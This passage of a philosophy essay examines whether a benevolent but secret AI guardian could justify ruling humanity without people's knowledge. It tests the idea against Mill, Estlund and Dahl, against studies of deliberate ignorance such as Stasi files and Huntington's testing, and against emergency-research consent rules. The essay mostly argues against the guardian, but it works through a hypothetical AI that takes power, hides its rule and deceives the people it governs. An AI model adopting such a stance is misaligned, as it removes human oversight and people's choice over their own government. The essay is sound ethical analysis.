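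The paternalist can easily answer Mill's first argument. Critics such as James Fitzjames Stephen and H. L. A. Hart doubted that ordinary adults know their interests as well as Mill supposed, and a guardian with almost unlimited knowledge would make far fewer mistakes than a Victorian official. The paternalist can correctly add that Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others, which covers wars and epidemics. But a guardian that protects people from one another is not acting paternalistically, so its case doesn't depend on whether they would choose ignorance.

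The paternalist can reply to Feinberg that people who do not know about a danger are not facing it voluntarily. This would allow the guardian to intervene, but only until people know what they are doing. If the guardian keeps them ignorant so that it can keep intervening, it is causing the ignorance that it uses as its excuse.

Mill's second argument is harder to answer. The best reply is that choosing ignorance can also be someone's own way of living, and that the paternalist is whoever forbids it. This seems right about a person who has actually chosen ignorance, but the guardian's subjects have not made that choice, and Mill valued the choosing itself.

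### Knowing better and being the boss

David Estlund, in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), argues that even if the guardian knows better than anyone what should be done, it is a fallacy to conclude that the guardian should rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics may rule everyone else by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Estlund thinks expertise justifies power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable across a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, including many mistaken ones.

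*Why Not Epistocracy?* accepts that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but does not accept Mill's conclusion that educated people should have more votes. They might share a bias that cancels the benefit of their education, and a reasonable person could suspect this without being able to name the bias. Reasonable people could suspect the same of an AI, however well informed it was.

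The paternalist has several answers. Estlund himself notes that Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing. Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the standard does not block every argument for rule by those who know more. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan shifts the focus from experts to uninformed and irrational voters, who he argues should not be allowed to vote.

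Brennan's argument would justify taking power from bad voters, but it would not show that a guardian should have it. Mulligan's objection is more serious, but a guardian that appeals to people's hypothetical agreement can hardly reject Estlund's requirement that its power be acceptable to them. Aristotle's exception is the most promising, because a superintelligence might be that much wiser. But people would need some way to recognize such a ruler, and they would have no way to do so if it were hidden.

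### Dahl on guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed rule by guardians in connection with nuclear weapons, which seem to demand knowledge that few citizens have. He described guardians as an elite who know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and who have the virtue to pursue it. *The democracy and substantive justice* (Shaveko, 2024) sets out his objections to such rule. One is that even an elite that knows what is right may not do it unless the people control it. Another is that only the people themselves can determine who belongs to such an elite.

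Shaveko answers that governing takes virtues and skills which some people inevitably have more of than others. The paternalist can add that the guardian is benevolent by definition, so it needs no control. That is enough in an invented example, but people deciding whether to accept an actual hidden AI would have only its word, or its makers' word, that it was benevolent. The paternalist could still say that informed people would choose this guardian if they could see how good it was. But Dahl wanted the people to make the choice themselves, and this guardian appointed itself.

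### Preferences that the guardian has shaped

The guardian might raise generations of people who would sincerely prefer not to know. *Adaptive preferences* are, roughly, preferences that people change to fit the options they have. In the standard example, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides it never wanted them. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), points out that a fox which settles for other food while admitting the grapes are sweet has not adapted its preferences. Likewise, someone who would rather not hear about the guardian because she thinks no one could ever remove it may be making the best of a bad situation. Her preference is adaptive if she has persuaded herself that she would not want self-government even if she could have it.

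Enoch argues that preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them. If hidden rule is unjust, then agreement it has produced cannot justify it. Relying on that agreement is therefore circular, because the guardian would first have to show that its rule is just, which the agreement was supposed to help show.

Sunstein's standard has trouble with the same cases. In one of his examples, Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether cheap or expensive. Either way, she is better off as judged by herself. Sunstein thinks the standard still rules out plans she would dislike, but that choosing between these two requires considering her welfare directly. He admits that this is not entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Sugden adds that a person's judgment may change again in a new setting, so we cannot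 use it to decide which setting to put them in. People who had grown up under the guardian might be glad not to know about it, but might change their minds if they found out.

The paternalist can fairly reply that every society shapes what its members want. Rawls agrees, and concludes that principles of justice should not depend on the desires people happen to have. He thinks we should not even ask whether people might want superiors so strongly that autocracy would be acceptable.

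## Evidence that people sometimes prefer not to know

Whether people would choose not to know about a hidden guardian is partly a psychological question, and there is good evidence that people turn down important information about their own lives. Psychologists call this *deliberate ignorance*, choosing not to obtain information that one knows is available. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on condition that nobody told him which version he carried of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. His choice is fairly typical, but it is much less clear that not knowing about a hidden ruler is similar to not knowing about a gene.

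### Death, divorce and Christmas presents

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, put ten questions to 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Interviewers visited people at home, and the samples matched the population in age, sex, region and size of town. These are the German answers:

| Would you want to know... | No |
|---|---|
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% |
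| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% |
| as a newlywed, whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a football match you are watching on video? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% |
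| the sex of your unborn child? | 40.3% |

The Spanish answers were similar, though more Spaniards preferred not to know their Christmas presents in advance, and fewer preferred not to know the sex of a child before birth. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything they were asked about.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose questions that seemed likely to produce refusals, so the percentages are not a general rate at which people refuse information. They left out matters such as next week's winning lottery numbers, where knowing has only advantages. They also found no general preference for not knowing. Someone who would rather not know when they will die probably does not want to know the cause either. But their answer is almost no help in predicting whether they would have the sapphire tested, and the answers to the five more pleasant questions barely predicted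 one another. It would therefore be rash to use people's answers about death to infer what they want to know about their government.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals by anticipated regret. Suppose a woman of fifty is deciding whether to learn when she will die. She scores each possible answer by how much better or worse her life would be for knowing it, compared with not knowing. An early death might score −50, an average one 0 and a late one +20. Asking could leave her 50 worse off, while not asking could at most make her miss good news worth 20, so she will not ask if she wants to minimize her largest possible regret. A woman of twenty, for whom death is remote, might score the answers −10, 0 and +10 and have no preference.

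This rule ignores probabilities, so the older woman would refuse even if she were very unlikely to die early. That is a difficulty for the guardian's argument, which assumed that rational people choose what is worth more to them. Someone who refuses on this rule has judged that one possible answer would be very hard to bear, which is different from judging that ignorance is better on the whole.

The evidence that people choose ignorance to avoid regret is modest. People who preferred a sure gain to a lottery, a choice that also avoids regret, chose ignorance more often on all ten questions, but only by an average of four percentage points. People who preferred ignorance also bought life and legal insurance more often. This fits Gerald Dworkin's comparison of paternalism to an insurance policy, except that the insurance buyers could read the policy before they signed it.

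Economists who assume that people plan ahead would call most of these refusals a mistake, since knowing when a partner will die would help someone decide how much to save and how to spend the remaining time together. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero argue instead that refusing to know need not come from self-deception or moral weakness. The guardian's justification depends on their being right, because it rests on what *rational* people would choose. If the economists are right, the refusals are lapses of the kind that Dworkin's insurance was meant to cover, and a paternalist should tell people more.

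### Refusing a medical test

Answering a hypothetical question has no consequences, so people who had a real chance to find out provide better evidence. Huntington's disease gradually damages movement, thought and mood, and it has no cure. The child of someone with the gene variant has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a test can show whether they did before any symptoms appear. In the United Kingdom, only an estimated 17.4% of people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

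It does not follow that the other 82.6% refused. Some may not have known about the test or even about their risk, and others may never have got round to a decision. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, give a lower figure. They pooled 92 studies and six American datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and estimated how many people avoided information about five diseases or were likely to:

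| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |

The Alzheimer's figure rests on only three studies, and the true figure could be almost anything. "Avoiding" also includes putting off a visit to the doctor and not returning for a result. Ralph Hertwig, one of the paper's authors, calls a deliberate choice not to know "one possibility" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*.

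Still, the order of the diseases makes sense, because people can do a lot about diabetes but those with the Huntington's variant cannot prevent the disease. The guardian might compare its rule to Huntington's, because nobody could remove the guardian and the news would only upset people. But people can act on news about things they cannot remove. Had she known, the treaty campaigner could have spent her thirty years on something else. And if people *could* remove the guardian, its rule would be more like diabetes, where the information is useful and most people do not avoid it.

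Offer and colleagues found that people who trusted the medical system less avoided medical information more, with a correlation of −0.25. People who felt overwhelmed by information, or who feared stigma, also avoided it more. If a guardian's subjects said they would rather not know about its rule, the guardian should therefore not take this as a sign of trust or assume they were content to let it decide.

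People at risk of Huntington's give several reasons for declining the test. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* mentions worry about the effect on their children, fear of a bad result, and simply deciding not to know. In a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, people at risk feared receiving information they could never give back. Patients there may leave the testing procedure at any step and return to it later.

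Someone who declines a medical test can still take it next year, but nobody can unlearn a result, so declining keeps more options open. A guardian that stays silent can likewise reveal itself later, but it cannot take back an announcement. This is probably the best argument for the guardian's silence in the medical evidence. However, patients decide for themselves when to go back to the clinic, while under hidden rule only the guardian can decide to end the silence.

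### The files of the East German secret police

East Germany is a closer precedent for the guardian, because a secret organization there steered people's lives. By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 200,000 unofficial informants. It kept some people out of university, blocked careers and prevented travel, often without the victims knowing why. After the state collapsed, East German civil rights activists pressed for access to the files, and a 1991 law let people apply to read their own.

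Many East Germans did not want to see the files that the Stasi, the East German secret police, might have kept on them. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) cites a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, 277 (28%) had applied to see it. About 2.17 million people had applied by the end of 2020. Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate that there would have been about 5.25 million applications if everyone who suspected they had a file had asked to see it.

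To find out why, they advertised on the radio and in newspapers for people who believed they had a file and had not applied to read it. Of those who came forward, 134 went through a list of fifteen possible reasons and marked the ones that applied to them. The most common were these:

| Reason for not reading the file | Share |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague might turn out to be an informant | 58.2% |
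| A friend or relative might turn out to be an informant | 54.5% |
| It might become harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| Applying takes too much paperwork | 40.3% |
| The file would contain nothing new | 38.8% |

The respondents were volunteers with something to say about the subject, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who left a file unread. We also shouldn't take the most common reason, that the file was irrelevant, at face value. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also feared that someone close to them had been an informant. In longer interviews with 22 other volunteers, one man complained about the bureaucracy, then immediately added that he did not want to read who had betrayed him. He suspected a former partner, and a woman in the same group feared that the informant was her sister.

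People who chose not to read their Stasi files mostly wanted to protect their relationships. If the guardian works alone, learning about it would not expose a friend or relative as an informer, so the most common motives for leaving a Stasi file closed would give people no reason to avoid learning about the guardian. If it works through human helpers, some people might well prefer not to know which of their friends had been helping, but they could still want to know that the guardian exists.

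None of the 22 reported severe oppression such as prison or physical abuse, and Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who had suffered it might feel compelled to read their files. Roland Jahn, whom the Stasi persecuted and who later ran the archive, learned from his file that a tutor's report had got him expelled from university and that his lawyer, whom he had considered a friend, was an informant. Jahn said that knowing this helped him take back the life that had been stolen from him. A benevolent guardian would presumably not have put Jahn in prison, but it might have kept him out of university for some good reason, and he would have had the same interest in finding out.

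Others left their files unread for political reasons. One man who still thought of himself as a loyal East German would not ask the new Germany's permission to see what he regarded as his own file. Another described not reading his as an act of opposition. They could protest in this way because everyone knew the files existed, whereas people who have never heard of the guardian cannot protest by refusing to deal with it.

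All these people already knew that the Stasi had existed and roughly what it had done. They turned down only the details, after the Stasi had lost its power. The study therefore gives some support to a guardian that announces itself and lets people decide how much to read about its dealings with them, but much less to one that hides its existence while it still rules.

### Not knowing what happens to other people

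Recent work also studies ignorance that benefits one person at another's expense. Typically, a participant chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger and can find out, at no cost, how the stranger would fare. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* describes an analysis of 22 such studies with more than 6,000 people. About 40% chose not to know, which let them keep more for themselves without feeling guilty. Another 40% or so sought the information so that they could help. People may have more than one reason for choosing not to know, and *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tests whether they do so only to avoid appearing selfish.

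This matters because the guardian's good works also do harm, and the harm may fall on people other than those who benefit. If the guardian keeps a woman from taking a job abroad, the people who benefit from her staying at home might be happy not to hear about her. Their preference would be sincere, but it would be a poor reason for not telling her what the guardian did.

According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study*, Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg argued in February 2026 that people put off painful news but also seek it out when they are uncertain, even if it is useless. For instance, shoppers check the price of something they have already bought to see whether they lost money. Any of the guardian's subjects who began to suspect something might also go looking for the truth.

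### Being told that one's life is a simulation

The experiments closest to the guardian's case come from a dispute about happiness. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel to them. When Dan Weijers asked 79 students Nozick's question, 84% preferred reality.

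Felipe De Brigard turned the question round. He asked students to imagine a stranger at the door who explains that, owing to a mix-up, their whole life so far has been a simulation. Would they like to be unplugged? As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, the answers depended on what was waiting outside:

| What the students heard about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
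| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |

De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People want to stay where they are, whether they live in reality or imagine that they live in a machine. He defended this view again in a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, which also mentions risk aversion.

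De Brigard's results are weaker than they look. Each version went to only about 24 students, so the 13% who chose reality were three people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the 13% as the result of reversing Nozick's question and leaves out that reality in this version was a prison. Most people would reject life in prison whatever they thought of the status quo. The Monaco version is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life that sounds very pleasant. But De Brigard never put Nozick's original question to his own students, so his results can't show how much of the difference came from reversing it.

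In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to measure the effect more carefully by describing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is the status quo. Boris was much happier in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember having chosen. About 55% of the students thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

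That is a rise of roughly 40 percentage points, but status quo bias accounts for only part of it. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the status quo neutral.

Some of what looks like status quo bias may be loyalty to other people. Basil Smith had objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging. Weijers tested the idea by offering 140 Americans a place in a machine, and 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 heard the same story, except that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own. Of these, 68% thought they should accept. Reality was a good deal less attractive without the people in it. (The 42% is also far above the 16% that Weijers got from a similar question a few years earlier,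 which suggests that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.)

If loyalty explains why people stay in the machine, their choice gives the guardian little justification for keeping its rule secret. Under hidden rule, friends and relatives are real and would still be there if the guardian revealed itself. Someone who would stay in a simulation for her husband's sake has no similar reason to want the guardian to keep quiet.

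Another experiment is even more relevant to secrecy. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people whether a man called Boris should choose real life or life in the machine. Either way, Boris would be equally happy, forget his choice and believe he was living in reality. Of the 81, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box, or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

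The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious flaw that Rowland's study did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. It would have been better to offer that answer, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who did not care would presumably have split about evenly between the two boxes.

Together with Weijers's Boris case, this suggests that most people would rather not be deceived about their lives, but many would accept deception in return for much greater happiness. The guardian can fairly claim that peace is worth a lot. But if a guardian people knew about could provide nearly as much peace, most people's answer may be closer to the one Rowland's participants gave.

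Status quo bias creates a further problem for the guardian, because it would favour whatever arrangement people already had. It would count against the guardian if people were asked before it took over, but in its favour if they learned about it after fifty peaceful years. Approval that the guardian could win only by already being in place would be weak support for its rule. It is also unclear whether the bias favours *hidden* rule, since people who have just learned about the guardian are no longer ignorant of it.

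### The right not to know

The law protects some people who would rather not know. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 entitles people to any information collected about their health, but requires doctors to respect the wishes of those who do not want to hear it. In its declaration on the human genome that year, UNESCO called for respect for each person's right to decide whether to be told the results of a genetic examination.

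Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether there should be a right not to know. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that respect for autonomy cannot support such a right, because people are less able to govern their own lives when they lack information relevant to important choices. Tuija Takala defends a right to remain ignorant of one's own genes. Roberto Andorno also defends a right not to know, but he bases it on autonomy, since deciding what to find out about oneself is one way of running one's life. He allows that the right may give way when other people are at risk.

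The guardian cannot rely on Harris and Keywood. Andorno looks more helpful, but he thinks people have to activate the right not to know by saying that they do not want to know. A doctor cannot presume this wish, because nobody can tell in advance which patients would rather not hear. The guardian cannot appeal to such a right, because it never gives the people it rules a chance to say whether they want to know.

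The guardian could reply that asking people whether they want to know would reveal that there is something to know. Doctors face this difficulty too, since a doctor who says "I have found something, would you like to hear about it?" has already told the patient a good deal. But doctors can often avoid it by asking before the test, when they do not know the result themselves. The nearest equivalent would be to ask people before anyone built a guardian.

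### Ignorance that nobody chose

The people in the medical and Stasi studies knew which question they were leaving unanswered. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's definition of deliberate ignorance requires this and excludes cases where someone else withholds the information, such as a doctor who does not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. The guardian withholds information as that doctor does. By this definition its subjects are not deliberately ignorant, so figures for deliberate ignorance do not directly apply to them.

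The people who refused could also change their minds. Watson could have asked about the gene a year later, and an East German whose sister had died could apply for the file after the funeral. A refusal often means "not now", which gives it much less weight. Someone who tells a survey that she would rather not know about a secret ruler may mean only that, but the guardian would be taking her answer as permission to keep her ignorant for life.

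Opinion polls about AI in government have a related limit. Someone who says he would trust an AI to set the budget is picturing an AI he has heard of, and perhaps one he could vote out. To get relevant evidence, pollsters would have to ask about secret guidance and include a guardian that acts openly among the choices. Even then, the answers would concern an imaginary case, and De Brigard's students gave very different answers when one detail of such a case changed.

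The guardian could try to give its subjects a real choice by sending every adult a sealed envelope marked "How the world is governed", with a note saying that the contents might be upsetting and that nobody had to look. People who left the envelope shut would have chosen ignorance much as Watson did, and they could open it whenever they liked.

Watson could stay ignorant of his gene without stopping his neighbour from learning about hers. A secret ruler is different, because anyone who finds out can tell everyone else. To keep the secret from people who would rather not know, the guardian also has to keep it from people who want to know. Only about 4% of the Germans surveyed wanted to know when they would die, but even if only the same share of the world's eight billion people wanted to know who governs them, that would be more than 300 million people.

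## How medicine sets limits on acting without consent

The guardian's defenders may compare it to a doctor treating an unconscious patient. Regulators have spent decades working out when doctors may treat people who cannot answer. Their rules require a good deal in place of consent, but they do not require a prediction that the patient would have agreed.

The strictest rules concern research. A doctor may give an unconscious patient standard emergency treatment, but testing a new treatment is harder to justify, because nobody yet knows whether it is better than the standard one. American researchers used to rely on *deferred consent*, which meant enrolling patients first and asking them or their families later. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) mentions a deferred-consent study of 531 patients in which only six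 families reacted badly. Regulators still ruled the practice out in 1993, because it was not legally equivalent to informed consent. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a narrow permission called the *exception from informed consent*.

### The American exception

Researchers ran more than 40 trials under the exception in its first two decades, with over 45,000 patients, according to Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*. The government publishes the current rule online as the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics committee may approve a trial under it only if the committee finds that all of these conditions hold, and a doctor with no other part in the trial agrees:

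1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to learn whether the new treatment is safe and works.
2. The patients are too ill to consent, treatment has to start before their legal representatives could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify in advance who will need it.
3. Taking part could directly benefit the patients themselves. Animal and other earlier studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and the alternatives.
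4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
5. The researchers have worked out how soon treatment must start, and they will use that time to try to reach a legal representative and ask for consent.
6. The researchers have a consent form and procedure ready for any patient or representative they do manage to ask.
7. The trial includes additional protections for the patients.

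Most of the additional protections concern publicity. Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publicly tell those communities about their plans and the risks and expected benefits. Afterwards they must publish the results and describe who took part. An independent committee must monitor the data during the trial. If the researchers can get neither the patient's consent nor a representative's, they must try, where feasible, to reach another family member in time and ask whether he or she objects.

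Patients must also be told about the trial "at the earliest feasible opportunity", and that they may leave it at any time without penalty. If a patient is still incapacitated, a representative or relative must be told first, and the patient must be told after recovering enough. If the patient has died, the researchers must tell the family if they can. None of these requirements can be waived. To make that clear, in 2013 the FDA deleted a phrase about waivers from its guidance, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011).

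The requirement about identifying people in advance is especially hard for a hidden guardian to meet. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), the FDA answered a commenter who asked about people whom researchers could have approached beforehand. It said that researchers may then enrol only those who agreed, which excludes both people who refused and people who never decided. The exception exists because researchers cannot know in advance who will have a cardiac arrest, for example. The guardian knows in advance that it will rule everyone, so by this standard people's silence would exclude them from its rule.

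Another commenter objected to condition 4, asking why it should matter whether researchers could run the study with people who can consent, if taking part is good for patients. The FDA answered that a patient's own consent is better than a representative's, and a representative's is better than the exception, so researchers should use the best of these that they can. Benefit to the patient is necessary, but it is not enough when researchers could ask people who can consent. By the same reasoning, a guardian that could do some of its work openly would have to do that part openly, even if everyone would be just as well off under secrecy.

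### What the exception says about people who would refuse

The FDA based the exception on the prospect of direct benefit to the patient. One commenter read it as resting on hypothetical consent, with the FDA assuming that most patients would choose a promising treatment over one that often fails. The FDA may well have believed this, but it did not give it as the basis for the rule. It treated predicted refusal as a reason against enrolment, and said it "would not consider writing a rule" that let researchers skip consent because patients would say no.

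Some communities, often minority or poor ones, distrust medical research more than others, and more of their members would refuse to take part. The Indian Health Service pointed out that if researchers enrol people without asking, more people in these communities will end up in research against their will. The service accepted skipping consent where families were hard to reach, for instance because they had no telephone, but not where families were likely to refuse. The FDA agreed with this distinction.

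In practice the exception inevitably includes some people who would have refused. Feldman and colleagues report that 15.7% of the people asked said they would not want to be enrolled. If the 45,000 patients had felt the same way, about 7,000 of them would have been unwilling. Doctors have the excuse that they cannot tell which patients these are. A guardian that can predict everyone's answer lacks that excuse, because the better its predictions are, the more exactly it knows whom it is ruling against their will.

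People who object can sometimes protect themselves by *opting out*, which means registering a refusal in advance. Commenters suggested medical bracelets for this, and the FDA encouraged researchers to help people avoid trials they would object to. It also wanted hospitals to check patients' files for earlier instructions when there was time. A bracelet works because the trial is a single intervention involving a few people, and the ambulance crew can give the wearer the usual treatment instead. The guardian has no such alternative for someone who opts out, because it would still be steering the world that person lives in.

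### Europe and the Declaration of Helsinki

In emergency clinical trials, Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* lets researchers inform patients and seek their consent after enrolling them. The patient must have a sudden life-threatening or otherwise serious condition, there must be scientific grounds to expect that taking part could directly benefit them, and there must be no time to get consent from a representative.

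This is stricter than the American rule in two ways. The trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with the standard treatment, whereas the American rule allows any risk that is reasonable in the circumstances. The researcher must also certify not knowing of any earlier objection by the patient.

The rules also differ on what happens when the patient wakes up. American researchers have to tell patients that they are in a trial and may leave it. European researchers have to ask for the patient's consent to continue once the patient can answer, even if a representative has already consented. If the patient refuses, they must also explain the right to object to the use of data already collected. In an FDA trial those data stay in, because the agency wants to judge a product on everything that happened to the people who received it.

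The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in October 2024) sets out ethical principles but is not a law. It allows research on unconscious patients only if the study requires people with the condition that stops them from consenting. Researchers may not, for example, test a skin cream on people in comas just because they are convenient to study. If no representative is available to consent for a patient and the research cannot wait, it may go ahead with an ethics committee's approval, but the researchers must seek consent to continue as soon as possible. The research must either be likely to benefit the patients personally or carry only minimal risk and burden.

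The 2024 text also asks researchers to engage with communities before, during and after a study. The ethics committee must be independent enough to resist pressure from the researchers, must include a member of the public, and can suspend a study under way. Researchers may consult community representatives, but may not enrol anyone who is able to consent unless that person freely agrees. Nearly all adults under a hidden guardian are able to consent, so the declaration's allowance for unconscious patients would not cover them.

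### Asking the public beforehand

Most researchers who use the American exception consult communities partly through surveys, so there is unusually good evidence of how people answer a question about hypothetical consent. Feldman and colleagues collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the FDA by October 2017. They came from 27 trials and covered 42,448 people, about two fifths of whom had answered calls to randomly dialled numbers. The rest were people whom researchers met at community meetings, fairs and similar places. Depending on the survey, people said whether they accepted enrolment without consent in principle, for a relative, for themselves or in their community:

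| Enrolment without consent | Yes | No | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In principle | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| For a family member | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| For oneself | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| In one's community | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% |

It seems odd that more people would allow such a trial in their town than would approve of such trials at all. Lecouturier and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier surveys. In most of them, about half the respondents rejected research without consent in general, although more would take part themselves.

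One suggested explanation is that people dislike deciding for others, which could be why they accept more for themselves than for a relative. But as Feldman and colleagues point out, this cannot explain the gap between answers about the community and answers about the principle, since both questions are about other people.

Wording probably explains some of the difference. Surveys variously asked people whether they would "want to be enrolled", would "be willing" or would "be okay with being included", the last of which is a low bar. How researchers found people also mattered. In community settings, 89.9% accepted a local trial and 53.8% accepted the principle, compared with 80.6% and 68.2% of people reached by random dialling. Different numbers of people answered each question, so we cannot assume that the same people held both views.

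The answers may also be consistent. A question about a local trial describes a particular treatment for a particular emergency, while a question about the principle covers trials that nobody has described yet, so a person can reasonably accept the local trial and reject the principle. The guardian should be wary of this difference, because it could get high approval by asking about the wars it prevented one at a time, and much lower approval by asking whether something should have the power to do such things without telling anyone.

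Support for research without consent also depends on the details of the study. In a British survey that Lecouturier and colleagues describe, 92% of outpatients would take part without consent if the risk was minimal, but only 67% if it was moderate. In an American survey, 83% of emergency patients supported being given an experimental drug without consent by their doctor, but only 70% supported it as part of a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Among patients at a geriatric clinic, support fell from 67% to 48%. Yet patients in a trial have an ethics committee looking after them, which patients given an unproven treatment by their doctor may lack.

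### Which groups approved less

Survey groups with more African American respondents approved less. For each additional ten percentage points of African American respondents, the odds of approving in principle were about 30% lower, enough to reduce approval from 60% to about 51%. Groups with more men were less likely to approve of enrolment for oneself, one's family and one's community, but did not clearly differ in approval in principle.

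These are comparisons between groups, and Feldman and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from them. A group with many Black respondents might have differed in other ways, such as income, which the surveys did not report reliably. A later study of an epilepsy trial looked at individuals and found that Black participants were about as accepting as others at first, but less accepting once the interviewer stressed that nobody had asked for consent beforehand.

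The same groups were underrepresented in the surveys. African Americans made up 16.7% of the Americans surveyed but 29.3% of the patients enrolled at American sites. Men made up 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of patients. Researchers sometimes adjusted for the shortage of men, but only to match the general population, which has a smaller share of men than the population of people injured by gunshots or motorcycle crashes. The overall approval figures are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be among the people the trials enrolled.

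Even a guardian that predicted everyone's answer, and so had no sampling problem, would have to decide what to do about groups who distrust it for good historical reasons. Averaging their answers with everyone else's would hide their distrust.

### Asking the patients afterwards

People who have been through a trial can say more about it than people imagining one. The PAMPer trial, which ran from 2014 to 2017, tested giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly bleeding patients being flown to hospital. The death rate was 9.8 percentage points lower among patients who got plasma. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020), Campwala, Guyette and colleagues then telephoned the patients enrolled without consent at the Pittsburgh site, or the relatives who had later agreed to their staying in the trial. They completed 93 interviews, covering 70 of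 the 169 patients.

The researchers had advertised the trial on radio, in newspapers, on YouTube and with flyers, and anyone could request an opt-out bracelet. None of the 93 interviewees remembered hearing about the trial beforehand or had known they could opt out. When the interviewer explained the bracelets, 8.6% said they would have used one. Nearly half did not remember that they or their relative had been in the trial, so some may have forgotten the publicity too. But a right to opt out does not protect people who don't know about it, even when researchers have tried hard to publicize it.

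Most people were nonetheless happy with what had happened. Campwala and colleagues asked for their views before mentioning the results, after telling them plasma had saved lives, and again after asking them to imagine it had made no difference or done harm.

| Share agreeing | Before the results | After the real results | Imagining neutral or bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad to have been enrolled | 90.3% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
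| Enrolment without consent was right in their own case | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| Enrolment without consent was right for the trial in general | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

The 88.2% and the 73.0% from the public surveys come from different people and mostly from different trials, so the gap between them doesn't show that people underestimate how much they will approve. Feldman and colleagues found no survey from the plasma trial in the FDA's files to compare with. The figures for imagined bad results may also be too high, because everyone had just heard that the real results were good.

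It is also unclear what the respondents approved of. Only 43.0% agreed with choosing treatments at random, as the trial was designed to do, even after hearing the good results. About 80% thought that doctors who do research care only about what is best for each patient. Someone who believes that may be approving of treatment chosen by a doctor's best judgment rather than at random.

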